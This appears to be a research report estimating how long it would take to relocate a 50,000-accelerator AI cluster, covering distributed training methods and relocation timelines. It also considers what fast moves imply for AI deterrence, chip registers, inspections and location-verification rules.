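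Those results are for a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every piece of text. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which have many specialized parts and use only a few at a time. Adding experts makes the gradient larger but adds little calculation that can run during the exchange. Meta can instead give each building different layers of the model, so that only intermediate results have to pass between buildings. In a test with 128 accelerators, 128 experts and very low-bandwidth links, this was 49 percent faster than data parallelism. But engineers have to choose the right arrangement for each model and network. Longer distances also bring more errors. Li and colleagues found that data packets were lost more than 20 times as often between regions as within a building.

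Epoch AI estimates that a hypothetical network of 23 sites, joined by 4,800 kilometers of fiber, could train a 72-trillion-parameter model using 10 gigawatts. Each link would carry 6 petabits per second, and exchanging data between sites would lengthen training by at most 5 percent. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

The reference cluster would need much less fiber. In Epoch AI's design, one fiber pair carries 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second each, or about 51 terabits per second in total. At that speed, exchanging the gradient of a trillion-parameter model would take about 0.3 seconds, or 3 percent of a ten-second step, so one fiber pair between neighboring sites could be enough for ten sites to train as one cluster.

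Getting the fiber in time is the harder part. Epoch AI estimates that underground installation costs about $53,000 per kilometer, so 500 kilometers would cost roughly $27 million, but permits for a route through several states would be complicated. Waiting for a new route could easily cancel out the time saved by using smaller sites. Leasing existing fiber would avoid that delay but limit the choice of sites.

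### Letting each site work alone

The alternative is to exchange results less often. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced a method for this called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and trains it alone, on its own share of the data, for a fixed number of steps. It then subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. For M sites that each train for H steps, the sites calculate:

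average difference = (1/M) × the sum over all sites of (starting parameters − parameters after H steps)

They use this average to update the shared model, then all start again from the result. The update also includes momentum, so changes that keep pointing in the same direction build up over several rounds. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) found that eight groups of machines training this way did as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

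DiLoCo isn't mathematically equivalent to ordinary training. Each site's copy of the model diverges from the others between synchronizations, and the average of several good models can be worse than any of them. Loss tends to increase with more sites and with longer gaps between synchronizations.

Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a newer version that spreads the traffic out. It divides the model into 24 fragments and sends one after each step while the accelerators keep calculating. A central program combines whatever updates have arrived, so a slow or broken site doesn't delay the others. In Google's test, compressing each exchanged number from 16 bits to four raised the model's error by 0.09 percent, while compressing it to two bits raised the error by 32 percent.

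In Google's simulation of eight data centers training a 5-billion-parameter model with five-second steps, each site needed 0.17 gigabits per second to stay busy 95 percent of the time with the new method, compared with 40 for ordinary training. If the requirement grows in proportion to model size, a trillion-parameter model with ten-second steps would need about 17 gigabits per second with the new method and 4,000 with ordinary training. Ordinary commercial lines can easily carry 17 gigabits per second, and NERSC had a 400-gigabit-per-second connection between its two sites in 2015.

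### Training runs over ordinary lines

Outside simulation, Google has trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight groups of accelerators in four regions of the United States. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the groups were connected at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and that training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods on the same lines. Google's researchers call the comparison somewhat contrived, because nobody planning ordinary training would use such slow lines. The more useful result is that the scattered groups ran about as fast as groups in a single data center.

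Other projects have used much slower connections. Covenant-72B was the largest model pretrained over the public internet when Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues described it in *Covenant-72B* (March 2026). Up to 20 participants trained it at a time, most with eight accelerators each. In each round, they trained separately for 20 minutes, then spent 70 seconds exchanging results. To make this possible, they sent only the largest 1 in 64 changes, at two bits each, and saved what they left out for later rounds. That probably explains why two bits worked here but not in Google's test.

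| Run | Parameters | Sites | Connection | Time spent calculating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 | Internet | 82% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 | 500 megabits per second down, 110 up | 94.5% |
| Google's test (2026) | 12 billion | 8 groups in 4 regions | 2 to 5 gigabits per second | Nearly 100% |

Covenant-72B did about as well on standard tests as Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in the ordinary way on almost twice as much text. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the two models were trained on different data, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much the slow connections reduced Covenant-72B's performance.

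Governments have started using these methods too. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes how three US nuclear weapons laboratories jointly continued training Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters. The laboratories shared model weights, but each kept its own data. They later moved the system to classified machines, including the supercomputer El Capitan. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reports training a 0.6-billion-parameter model on three public supercomputers, LUMI, Frontier and Snellius, each with its own hardware and job queue.

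All these training runs are small by frontier standards. Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 1,000 times as many, based on Epoch AI's figures.

### How much computing power is lost

Even a site that is always busy can contribute less than it would in a single cluster, because low-communication training makes less progress per calculation. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, tested DiLoCo, a low-communication method, with different model sizes and numbers of sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) concludes from their results that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the available computing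 power by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing power as one site to make the same progress.

The same rule gives rough estimates for the reference cluster:

| Number of sites | Computing needed | Equivalent size in one place | Length of a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1× | 50,000 accelerators | 100 days |
| 10 | 1.6× | 32,000 accelerators | About 157 days |
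| 100 | 2.5× | 20,000 accelerators | About 245 days |

These estimates of the losses may be too high. In Google's newer tests with eight groups, models of up to 9 billion parameters matched ordinary training, with average benchmark scores of 64.1 and 64.4 percent in one comparison. Google also found that its method improves relative to ordinary training as models grow, which is encouraging for frontier models.

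Other results are less favorable. A 2-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with 16 groups than with eight. Google's paper also cites a study by Acker and colleagues in which a variant of DiLoCo was worse than ordinary training from the start. Rahman (2026) estimates in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that training at roughly the scale of GPT-4 would cost about three times as much over slow connections as in one data center, and that the penalty grows with the number of copies of the model. Nobody has published a test at frontier scale, so the loss for ten sites could plausibly be from almost nothing to about a third, and the estimate for 100 sites is little more than a guess.

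### Reinforcement learning and inference

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across many sites than pretraining. Developers use it after pretraining to improve a model, especially at reasoning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and a training step makes the better attempts more likely. Generating the attempts usually takes more accelerator time than training on them. The attempts are independent, so different sites can generate them without exchanging data.

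Only the learning step needs a tightly connected cluster. That cluster sends the updated model to the other sites, which send back the model's attempts as text. Ten thousand attempts of 10,000 tokens each come to about 400 megabytes, which takes a fraction of a second to send over a 100-gigabit line. Sending out a trillion-parameter model takes 160 seconds, but the other sites can keep generating with the old version during the transfer. Epoch AI says developers often let the attempts come from a model two to five steps out of date. If each step takes a little over a minute, a 160-second transfer fits within that range.

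*TensorHub* (2026) tests this arrangement with two data centers. At first, each accelerator in the second data center waited 7.8 seconds for new weights in every 68-second step, or 11 percent of the time. When the machines there copied the weights from one another, only the first two accelerators had to wait, for 2.5 seconds. The company Prime Intellect ran a more widely scattered project, INTELLECT-2, which used more than 800 machines across the internet to improve a 32-billion-parameter model. Generating and checking the model's attempts took four times as much computing as training on them.

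At that ratio, the reference cluster would need only about 10,000 accelerators in one place for reinforcement learning. They would draw about 22 megawatts, and the other 40,000 could be almost anywhere.

Inference needs even less communication between sites. A seven-rack container has enough memory for a complete trillion-parameter model, so it can process requests without exchanging data with other sites. The owner has to send each version of the model to a site only once. Spreading the hardware across sites can still waste some capacity if one site is overloaded while another is idle, but software can direct new requests to the idle one.

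| Job | Data that has to travel between sites | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | The whole gradient | Every step |
| Low-communication pretraining | Changes to the model, often compressed | Every 30 to 500 steps, or a fragment at a time |
| Generating attempts for reinforcement learning | The model one way, text the other | Every step or every few steps |
| Inference | The model, then requests and answers | Once per version for the model |

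### Why scattering might cost little

An owner can accept a fairly large slowdown in training if the alternative is a long wait for power. Using ten sites linked by ordinary network connections might add two months to a 100-day pretraining run, whereas a new grid connection for the whole cluster takes two to three years. If fiber is available between the sites, the delay could shrink to a few days. Pretraining is also only part of the work, and Epoch AI expects much of the computing power in future clusters to go to generating synthetic data and reinforcement learning attempts, which are easy to split across sites.

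Epoch AI doubts that scattered projects will catch up with the frontier this decade, mainly because it thinks volunteers and small companies will struggle to gather enough hardware. It expects slow connections to be a lesser problem. Gathering hardware is not an obstacle for the reference cluster's owner, who already has 50,000 accelerators.

One advantage of using many sites is that a failure at one doesn't have to stop the others. Google simulated 150,000 chips that each failed once a year on average. Dividing them into eight independent groups raised the share of time spent on useful work from 88 to 98 percent. The groups also don't need identical chips, so an owner could combine relocated racks with newer containers.

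### Why it might cost a frontier model

Most of the favorable evidence comes from small experiments. Google's tests used roughly 1,000 chips and only simulated larger numbers, while Covenant-72B used roughly 160 accelerators at a time. The reference cluster is about 50 times larger than Google's and 300 times larger than Covenant-72B's. The three nuclear weapons laboratories found that some problems appeared only once the system was in regular use, and a frontier developer would probably find more.

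Li and colleagues say that for production runs, Meta considers only methods that leave the results of training unchanged, because other methods make it harder for researchers to find mistakes. Meta has so far paid for fast connections between buildings, although it has good reason to want cheaper ones. A developer that switched to DiLoCo during an emergency move would have to learn a new training method while rebuilding its cluster.

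Low-communication training also requires each site to hold the whole model. *FoMoE* (2026) notes that this often means exchanging hundreds of gigabytes at every synchronization, and proposes dividing a model's experts among the sites instead. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* describes DiLoCo's exchanges as still heavy and easily delayed by slow or failed sites. The paper's solution has been tested only on models of up to about a billion parameters.

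Small sites also create more physical work. A hundred containers in different places would each need a power connection, a cooling system, and technicians and spare parts within reach. The reference cluster is estimated to have about one interruption an hour, and at that rate each container would have one roughly every four days. Many would need only a restart, but some would need a technician to visit. Epoch AI's plan for a scattered frontier cluster avoids most of this work by using very large sites. The smallest has 300 megawatts, nearly three times what the whole reference cluster needs.

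Splitting one large site into ten is much easier to justify than splitting it into 100. Each of the ten would still be an 11-megawatt data center with its own staff, and the loss would be modest even on the pessimistic estimate. With 100 containers, the owner would rely on a pretraining method that nobody has shown to work at that scale. It would be safer to use containers for inference and reinforcement learning and keep a smaller cluster together for pretraining.

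## Estimating the total time for different starting points

An owner who keeps all 695 racks together has to wait for the slowest part of the move. Bontigui and colleagues give a rule for new data centers: a site goes live on the latest of three dates, when the building is ready, when power is available and when the accelerators have arrived. Finishing the building early earns nothing if the site is still waiting for power. Liquid-cooled racks add a fourth date, for cooling, and the network and tests come afterward:

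total time = latest of (racks arrived, building ready, power available, cooling ready) + network rebuilding + final tests

The total time starts on the day the owner decides to move. It equals the relocation time if the owner switches the old cluster off that day. If the old cluster keeps running while crews prepare the new site, the relocation time can be much shorter, but the total stays the same.

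### Which steps overlap

The work behind the four dates in brackets happens at the same time. Packing and trucking take three weeks at most, so they determine the finish date only if the destination is already complete. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty under which owners might have to move small groups of AI chips into monitored data centers, also warns that gathering the chips could take longer than expected because someone may first have to build the space.

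*NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz et al., 2026) calls the network perhaps the hardest part of a cluster to get running quickly. Crews can lay much of it while electricians and pipefitters are still working, but the paper mentions construction dust as a cause of faulty optical links, so an owner might leave some of the cabling until the dusty work is over.

Only some of the final testing can be done in parallel. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an acceptance test of 2 to 2.5 hours for every machine that joins a cluster or returns from repair. Software can test all 12,510 of the reference cluster's compute trays at once in an afternoon, whereas testing them one after another would take about three and a half years. Repairs take longer because they need technicians, and tests of large groups of machines can't start until the repairs are done. Skipping this stage is risky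 even with new machines. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on an open language model, both of the project's clusters needed a burn-in period, which exposed problems ranging from badly seated cables to software that listed the machines in the wrong order.

### The inputs

The table collects the durations from the earlier steps. Those marked "assumed" include analysts' estimates from industry data, because nobody measured these durations on a move like this one.

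| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racks packed and delivered | 9 days | 14 days | 21 days | Assumed: 200 workers, 100 trucks |
| Cabling, if the network is already installed | 2 days | 3 days | 7 days | Claimed by suppliers (Introl and Andersen) |
| Cabling left over after construction | 2 days | 14 days | 28 days | Claimed rates, assumed overlap |
| Final tests | 11 days | 18 days | 25 days | Assumed, using fault rates that Imbue measured |
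| Powered shell: wiring for dense racks | 3 months | 6 months | 10 months | Assumed, using surveyed waits for equipment |
| Powered shell: liquid cooling | 2 months | 4 months | 12 months | Assumed |
| Bare ground: groundworks | 4 months | 5 months | 6 months | Assumed by Bontigui and colleagues |
| Stocked containers: connection and site testing | 2 months | 4.5 months | 8 months | Assumed, mostly from the same model |
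| Modular building, ordered new | 12 months | 15 months | 18 months | Assumed by Bontigui and colleagues |
| Power supply, ordered new | 12 months | 18 months | 36 months | Assumed, partly from 20 measured US projects |

Reaching the low value for stocked containers requires about 50 crews to connect 100 containers in one month, followed by one month of shortened testing. The longer values include time for ordinary commissioning, with connection work overlapping the early tests. None of the inputs includes time for permits.

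### Four starting points

No source has published totals for moves like these. The ones below are calculated by putting the inputs into the formula.

| Starting point | Low | Middle | High | Critical path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipped and tested empty hall | 22 days | 35 days | 53 days | Packing and trucking, cabling, tests |
| Powered shell without liquid cooling | 3.4 months | 7 months | 14 months | Rack wiring; in the high case, new chillers |
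| Bare ground, containers and generators in stock | 6.4 months | 10.5 months | 16 months | Groundworks, then connecting and testing containers |
| Bare ground, everything still to order | 12.4 months | 19 months | 38 months | On-site power plant; in the high case, a grid connection |

A move into an equipped hall takes 35 days in the middle case, with 14 for delivery, three for cabling and 18 for tests. This assumes that an insurer allows only one rack per truck, so an owner willing to risk carrying more could save about five days. The formula also counts all the tests after the last delivery, but engineers can start on the first racks while others are still on the road, so a well-run move might save a few more days.

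The high case assumes that crews have to strip the racks and that the tests go badly. The tests could go badly because of the copper wiring that joins the 72 accelerators in each rack. Patel and Nishball (2025) reported in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* that this wiring still wasn't reliable after an extensive burn-in, and that operators lacked good tools for finding the faults. Operators have since learned to run large GB200 clusters, but moving used racks by truck could bring back some of these problems.

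Accounts of new installations are consistent with a total of several weeks. *Why AI Factories Need Proof Before Production*, from the cloud company CoreWeave, says it brought the newer GB300 racks into service "in a matter of weeks." *Three Weeks in Batam*, by rikkisnah, describes three weeks of work on site in Batam, Indonesia, where an Oracle team was starting up GB200 systems in March 2025. Both are weak evidence, because a supplier has an incentive to sound fast and one engineer's stay doesn't show how long the whole startup took.

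**Powered shell.** The building has its 110 MW, but it can't yet deliver 132 kW to each rack or remove the heat. New power distribution units take most of a year to arrive. The low estimate of three months is possible only if the owner has spare units or moves them from the old site, which requires switching off the old cluster at the start. The fastest schedule can therefore leave the cluster idle for the full 3.4 months. An owner who waits six months for new equipment finishes later but can keep the old cluster running for most of that time, which may be the better choice.

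**Containers and generators in stock.** The stock has to include outdoor coolers, batteries, switchgear and containers that fit GB200 racks, and the site needs a gas pipeline. Crews can have the generators running within weeks, but groundworks take about five months regardless of what is in stock. Quietly finishing the foundations beforehand would cut the middle case from 10.5 months to 5.5.

That is still far longer than NVIDIA's 14-day figure, which applies to a prepared site and containers with tested racks already inside. Here, crews have to load 695 used racks into 100 containers and make them work as one machine.

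**If everything still has to be ordered**, power takes 18 months in the middle case and the building takes 15. If the owner can buy fuel cells, which arrive in three to four months, the building becomes the slowest part and the total falls to about 16 months. The framework and roof account for little of the building time. Bontigui and colleagues report that the developer Compass puts them up in 18 to 21 days.

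Permits would change the estimates for the two bare-ground cases more than any plausible error in the cabling or test times. A private owner in the United States needs another 12 to 13 months to get permits before construction starts. That would bring the middle totals to about 23 months with equipment in stock and 28 or 29 months without.

### The first 10 percent and the last

Developers increasingly plan for the time to the last megawatt as well as the first, according to Bontigui and colleagues. In a relocation, the two times can be far apart. Ten percent of the reference cluster is about 70 racks, which need roughly 11 MW, and an owner can find cooling and wiring for those racks long before the rest. The estimates below therefore use the low readiness dates for the first racks and the middle dates for a full-scale job.

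| Starting point | First 10 percent working | Full-scale job |
|---|---|---|
| Equipped hall | 2 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Powered shell | 3.5 months | 7 months |
| Bare ground, equipment in stock | 6.5 months | 10.5 months |
| Bare ground, nothing ordered | 12.5 months | 19 months |

In an equipped hall, the first 70 racks arrive by the third day, and cabling and testing them takes about 11 more days. Their roughly 5,000 accelerators are enough to do useful research or serve many users, so the restart could reasonably be dated to about day 14, when these racks are ready, or to when the whole cluster is running.

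The last few machines take longer still to enter service. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a cluster of about 800 accelerators that had 21 faults in three months, 13 of them in the first month of full operation. Three of the faults needed replacement parts from suppliers, which took days to weeks to arrive. At the same rate, the reference cluster would have about 810 faults in its first month. The owner can prepare for some of these because it knows which machines had problems at the old site. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* found that machines with past failures were more likely to fail again even after repair, and its operators excluded them from large training runs. It would make sense for the owner to pack its failure-prone machines last or leave them behind.

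A full-scale job can also start before every cable works. Imbue found that its network could no longer route reliably around dropped links once about 10 percent of the network had problems. In tests of NVIDIA's newer design, Khashab and colleagues measured only 7 percent more delay when 10 percent of the links between switches had failed. The schedule for an older network like Imbue's should therefore include more time for cabling repairs.

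### Smaller clusters, larger clusters and more workers

The number of workers has a fairly small effect on the total time. Suppose that half of the 18 test days go to repairs, which take less time with more technicians, and the other half to burn-in and trial runs, which don't. With the same number of trucks, a move to an equipped hall then takes 33 days with one-fifth more workers and 38 days with one-fifth fewer, compared with 35 days originally. Changing the size of the packing crews has no effect because, at one rack per truck, they already work faster than the trucks.

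| Change | Total for an equipped hall |
|---|---|
| One-fifth fewer workers and trucks | 42 days |
| One-fifth fewer workers | 38 days |
| Middle case | 35 days |
| One-fifth more workers | 33 days |
| One-fifth more workers and trucks | 31 days |
| Twice as many workers, same trucks | 29 days |

Crew size matters most on bare ground with the equipment in stock, because nearly all the remaining work is construction. If construction speed is proportional to crew size, one-fifth more workers would cut the middle case from 10.5 months to about nine, and one-fifth fewer would lengthen it to 13. Extra workers help less in a powered shell, or on bare ground with nothing ordered, because they would mostly be waiting for deliveries.

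Space also limits how many people can work at once. Finishing the conventional mechanical and electrical work for a cluster this size in six months would take about 1,060 workers. Bontigui and colleagues put the peak at about 300 workers in a 50 MW hall, which would mean about 550 for 92 MW. The owner could run a second shift if it could find enough electricians.

The number of accelerators has a much larger effect. The same crews and trucks could move 10,000 accelerators into an equipped hall in about 15 days, but would need about 113 days to move 200,000. Four times as many crews and trucks would, in theory, cut the larger move to 35 days.

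Power and cooling are harder to scale up. A cluster of 10,000 accelerators needs about 22 MW, while one of 200,000 needs about 440 MW and about 220 large chillers. The next table uses the low readiness dates for the small cluster and the high dates for the large one, and it assumes that the large one has four times as many crews.

| Starting point | 10,000 accelerators | 50,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
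| Equipped hall | 15 days | 35 days | 35 days |
| Powered shell | 3.5 months | 7 months | 13 months |
| Bare ground, equipment in stock | 6.5 months | 10.5 months | 15 months |
| Bare ground, nothing ordered | 12.5 months | 19 months | 37 months |

The estimate of 35 days for 200,000 accelerators is the least plausible in the table. It assumes that an empty, liquid-cooled data center with 440 MW of spare power is available, and few owners would leave one idle for long.

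### Computing time lost in the move

A cluster of 50,040 accelerators that is off for 35 days loses about 1.75 million accelerator-days. For the slower starting points, the loss depends mostly on when the owner switches off the old site. If the owner times the shutdown so that the last rack arrives just as the new site becomes ready, the cluster is off for about 46 days in the middle case: 14 for delivery, 14 for the remaining cabling and 18 for tests.

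| Starting point, middle case | Switched off on the day of the decision | Switched off two weeks before the site is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Equipped hall | 1.75 million accelerator-days | 1.75 million |
| Powered shell | 10.7 million | 2.3 million |
| Bare ground, equipment in stock | 16.1 million | 2.3 million |
| Bare ground, nothing ordered | 29 million | 2.3 million |

Bontigui and colleagues estimate that idle AI hardware loses about $500,000 in value per megawatt each month, or $46 million a month for the reference cluster. Patel and Nishball put the full cost of a GB200 rack at about $3.9 million, including its share of networking and storage. Spread over five years, 695 of those racks cost $45 million a month. Both estimates come from the research firm SemiAnalysis, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be. At about $46 million a month,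 a 35-day move wastes about $53 million of hardware value, and 19 idle months waste nearly $900 million. The lost revenue could be twice as much or more.

Moving in batches reduces the loss. If the owner sends 10,000 accelerators at a time to an equipped hall and waits until each batch works before sending the next, each batch is off for about 15 days.

| Method | Until everything runs | Accelerator-days lost | Largest group at one site, at the worst point |
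|---|---|---|---|
| One lot | 35 days | 1.75 million | None |
| Five batches | 75 days | 0.75 million | 20,000 |

Moving in batches saves a million accelerator-days, but it leaves the owner without a complete cluster for 75 days instead of 35. Halfway through, 20,000 accelerators are at the old site, 20,000 are at the new one and 10,000 are in between. Batches suit inference, or the kind of reinforcement learning that spreads easily across sites. Moving all 50,000 at once is better for a pretraining run that needs them together, unless the owner can link the two sites and accept some slowdown. Moving in batches also requires working power, cooling and switches at both sites, and it extends the exposure by 40 days if the owner fears an attack on the old site.

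### How the estimates compare with real cases

The estimate for an equipped hall agrees well with the few cases that resemble it. The supercomputer Edison was offline for 35 days, which matches the middle value of the estimate, but this is partly a coincidence because Edison was a much smaller machine. xAI's first Memphis cluster is a better comparison. At the pace xAI went from installing the first rack to running all accelerators at once, 695 racks would take 37 days.

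xAI's start was faster than the middle case implies. According to NVIDIA, training began 19 days after the first rack arrived, when the site probably had about 32,000 accelerators. With the middle inputs, a cluster of that size would need about 26 days. xAI's machines were new, and nobody knows how large the earliest job was. The gap is a reason to take the 22-day low case seriously.

The seven-month middle case for a powered shell is longer than xAI needed in Memphis, where it had twice the reference cluster's hardware running together after about 4.8 months. But xAI had rented turbines and chillers on a scale that few others could match. Something close to the low case is a better planning estimate for an owner with similar money and connections. The middle case is for an owner that has to wait its turn for equipment.

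Twitter's movers took a third of the shortest delivery time used here, but they didn't have to deal with crates or coolant. The servers were unstable afterward, so the time saved in loading didn't restore reliable service any sooner.

Meta's northern tents in Ohio provide an independent check on the estimate for bare ground with nothing ordered. Epoch AI expected them to start about 18 months after land clearing began, close to the 19-month middle case, and waiting for a gas plant delayed them too. No company has described building on bare ground with everything in stock at this scale. The closest comparison is Amazon's target of 25 weeks from the start of construction to the first server room, while the estimate for the first 10 percent is 6.5 months, or 28 weeks.

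Real cases may also make moves look faster than they usually are, because companies publicize record builds and rarely publish schedules that slipped by a year. A typical owner is therefore more likely to take longer than the middle estimates than to finish sooner.

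## What relocation times mean for agreements on exposed AI sites

An owner with an already equipped hall can have the reference cluster running again about five weeks after switching it off. Starting from bare ground with nothing ordered takes more than a year and a half. People who disagree about AI deterrence and arms control tend to assume one of these situations or the other.

### Whether mobility undermines deterrence

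Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage can work as a deterrent because large AI sites are exposed and slow to replace. The usual reply is that a government expecting an attack would move its chips, perhaps into shelters or to several smaller sites.

Moving the chips to a bunker is less plausible than dispersing them, because a bunker for a large cluster takes years to build and fast trucks help only if it already exists. Ten smaller sites are easier to power, and splitting the cluster among them would probably reduce its computing power for training by at most a third. But the five-week estimate applies only if all ten sites already have power, liquid cooling and a network. A cluster would therefore be less exposed than Hendrycks and colleagues assume if its operator had a month's warning and a prepared destination, but not if it were caught by surprise.

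A government that lost one cluster might not need to move any hardware, because it could take over accelerators that other companies had already installed, much as Amazon's customers shifted their work to other regions after the strikes in the Gulf. Sabotage would then cause a delay shorter than the time needed to replace the site.

Mobility could also make a crisis more dangerous. Two hundred workers need about a week to empty the reference cluster's building. A rival that saw trucks at the loading dock might decide to attack within that week, before it lost the target. Yet the move might be innocent. Meta, for example, removed thousands of racks from its own buildings to make room for accelerators. Advance notice of large moves would reduce this risk, even between states that had no other agreement.

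### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors should mainly track chips. They judge that a state could probably hide a group of 5,000 AI chips if it already had them. Twenty such groups could carry out a training run that needed 100,000 chips. A government could afford this even if splitting the work raised the cost by 30 percent.

Searching buildings is also an indirect way to find AI chips. Most data centers don't hold any, and some run classified networks that governments would hesitate to show foreign inspectors. New AI chips come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants, so inspectors could track them from there.

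The figure of 5,000 refers to H100s, which would draw about 6 MW. The same number of GB200-generation accelerators needs about 11 MW with cooling. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that intelligence services could probably find a site with around 10,000 H100s, which would draw about 12 MW. A tenth of the reference cluster is therefore close to the limit of what a state could hide from its rivals. Both estimates are expert judgments, not results of trial searches. For sites with more than 50,000 chips, Scher and Thiergart think searching for buildings may work, though less reliably than tracking chips.

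Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each intended to detect violations even if the others fail. The three technical layers are security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

Network taps and power sensors at a declared site would detect a move almost immediately, because traffic and power use would stop. They wouldn't show where the racks had gone, and they can't detect undeclared chips. But a move this large involves hundreds of packers, drivers, electricians and network engineers, any of whom could report it. Baker and colleagues think governments could start the personnel programs with little preparation, but how well the programs work depends on how many people know and how loyal those people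 are. Governments could probably get around the technical layers until researchers solve several remaining security problems.

In May 2026, the US Senate passed a bill to reward whistleblowers who report illegal chip exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026).

### Registers, inspections, cameras and seals

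A chip register lists each chip's serial number, owner and location. It contains only what owners report, so inspectors have to visit sites and check a random sample. A small sample is enough to detect a large removal. Suppose 70 of the reference cluster's 695 racks are missing. If inspectors look for 44 racks chosen at random, the chance that they find at least one missing is:

1 − 0.9⁴⁴ = 99 percent

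If only seven racks are missing, inspectors have to look for almost half of the 695 to be equally sure. This assumes they can trust the serial numbers.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that governments could set up a register in less than a year. No international register of AI chips exists yet.

Cameras and seals cover the time between inspections. A camera at the loading dock records the first rack that leaves, and a broken seal shows that someone has opened a cabinet or door. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors watched the gates of former missile factories and could weigh or sometimes X-ray vehicles large enough to carry a missile, without having to enter the factories. A similar gate check would suit racks that weigh 1.36 tonnes each, and it would reveal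 little about the work inside. The equipment is ordinary, but governments haven't agreed to let one another install it at data centers.

### Checking a chip's location remotely

A location check doesn't require a visit. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

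greatest distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

A chip that replies within one millisecond is at most 100 kilometers away. Delays along the route can make it seem farther away, but not closer. This location check fails if someone extracts the chip's key and uses it to answer from another place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips protect their keys well enough against the most capable governments. They estimate that chips with better security would take at least two years to develop.

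A chip that is switched off can't reply, so the first sign of a move would be that chips stop replying. A few missing replies mean little because machines in a large cluster fail regularly. If 50,000 chips stopped replying together and didn't resume for several days, inspectors would have good reason to visit.

NVIDIA already has software for locating accelerators. On November 30, 2026, the company said that cloud providers outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips must use this tool, called Fleet Intelligence (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The tool covers more than 100,000 accelerators, about as many as two reference clusters have. It estimates their location from server data and signal delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026).

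NVIDIA hasn't said when the requirement starts. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best. Such a check would detect a move as long as Twitter's but could miss one across a city. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), notes that the tool is neither a built-in GPS device nor a remote off switch, and that NVIDIA will keep visiting customers to check whether delivered chips are still in place.

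### The Chip Security Act

US law may soon require some form of tracking. The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to set rules for tracking exported AI chips, either by location or through inventory checks. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that a House committee approved the act in March. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed on December 3 to attach it to the annual defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the act has a good chance of becoming law.

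How much the requirement would help depends on which options the Commerce Department chooses. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, statements from companies, and signals from the chips themselves. A company's statement would do little to expose a move that its own government had ordered. The committee's version also gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement.

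The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes NVIDIA, called the tracking rules "potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, argues that chips already report their temperature and power use, so having them report location too would take little technical change. NVIDIA's announcement in November leaves little doubt that tracking is feasible for customers who cooperate.

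Security is a more serious objection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location features could give attackers a new way into the chips. That risk depends on the design, and on-site inspections would avoid it.

The act is meant to stop smuggling, so it covers only exported chips. It wouldn't track accelerators that stay in the United States or those that China makes for itself. An agreement between the two countries would need a separate system to track those chips.

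### How often inspectors have to check

In the worst case, an owner switches off the cluster just after a check. Nobody notices until the next one, and inspectors then need time to rule out a mistake. They can confirm the move before the cluster restarts only if:

interval between checks + time to confirm a discrepancy < relocation time

Under the draft treaty, states update their chip registers every 90 days. Suppose this were the only check and confirmation took another week, so that inspectors confirmed a move 97 days after it began. If the owner switches off the cluster and moves it to a powered shell that still needs wiring and cooling, the relocation takes about 210 days in the middle case, and inspectors confirm it almost four months before the cluster restarts. If the owner moves it to an equipped hall instead, the cluster restarts after 35 days and has been running for two months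 when inspectors confirm the move.

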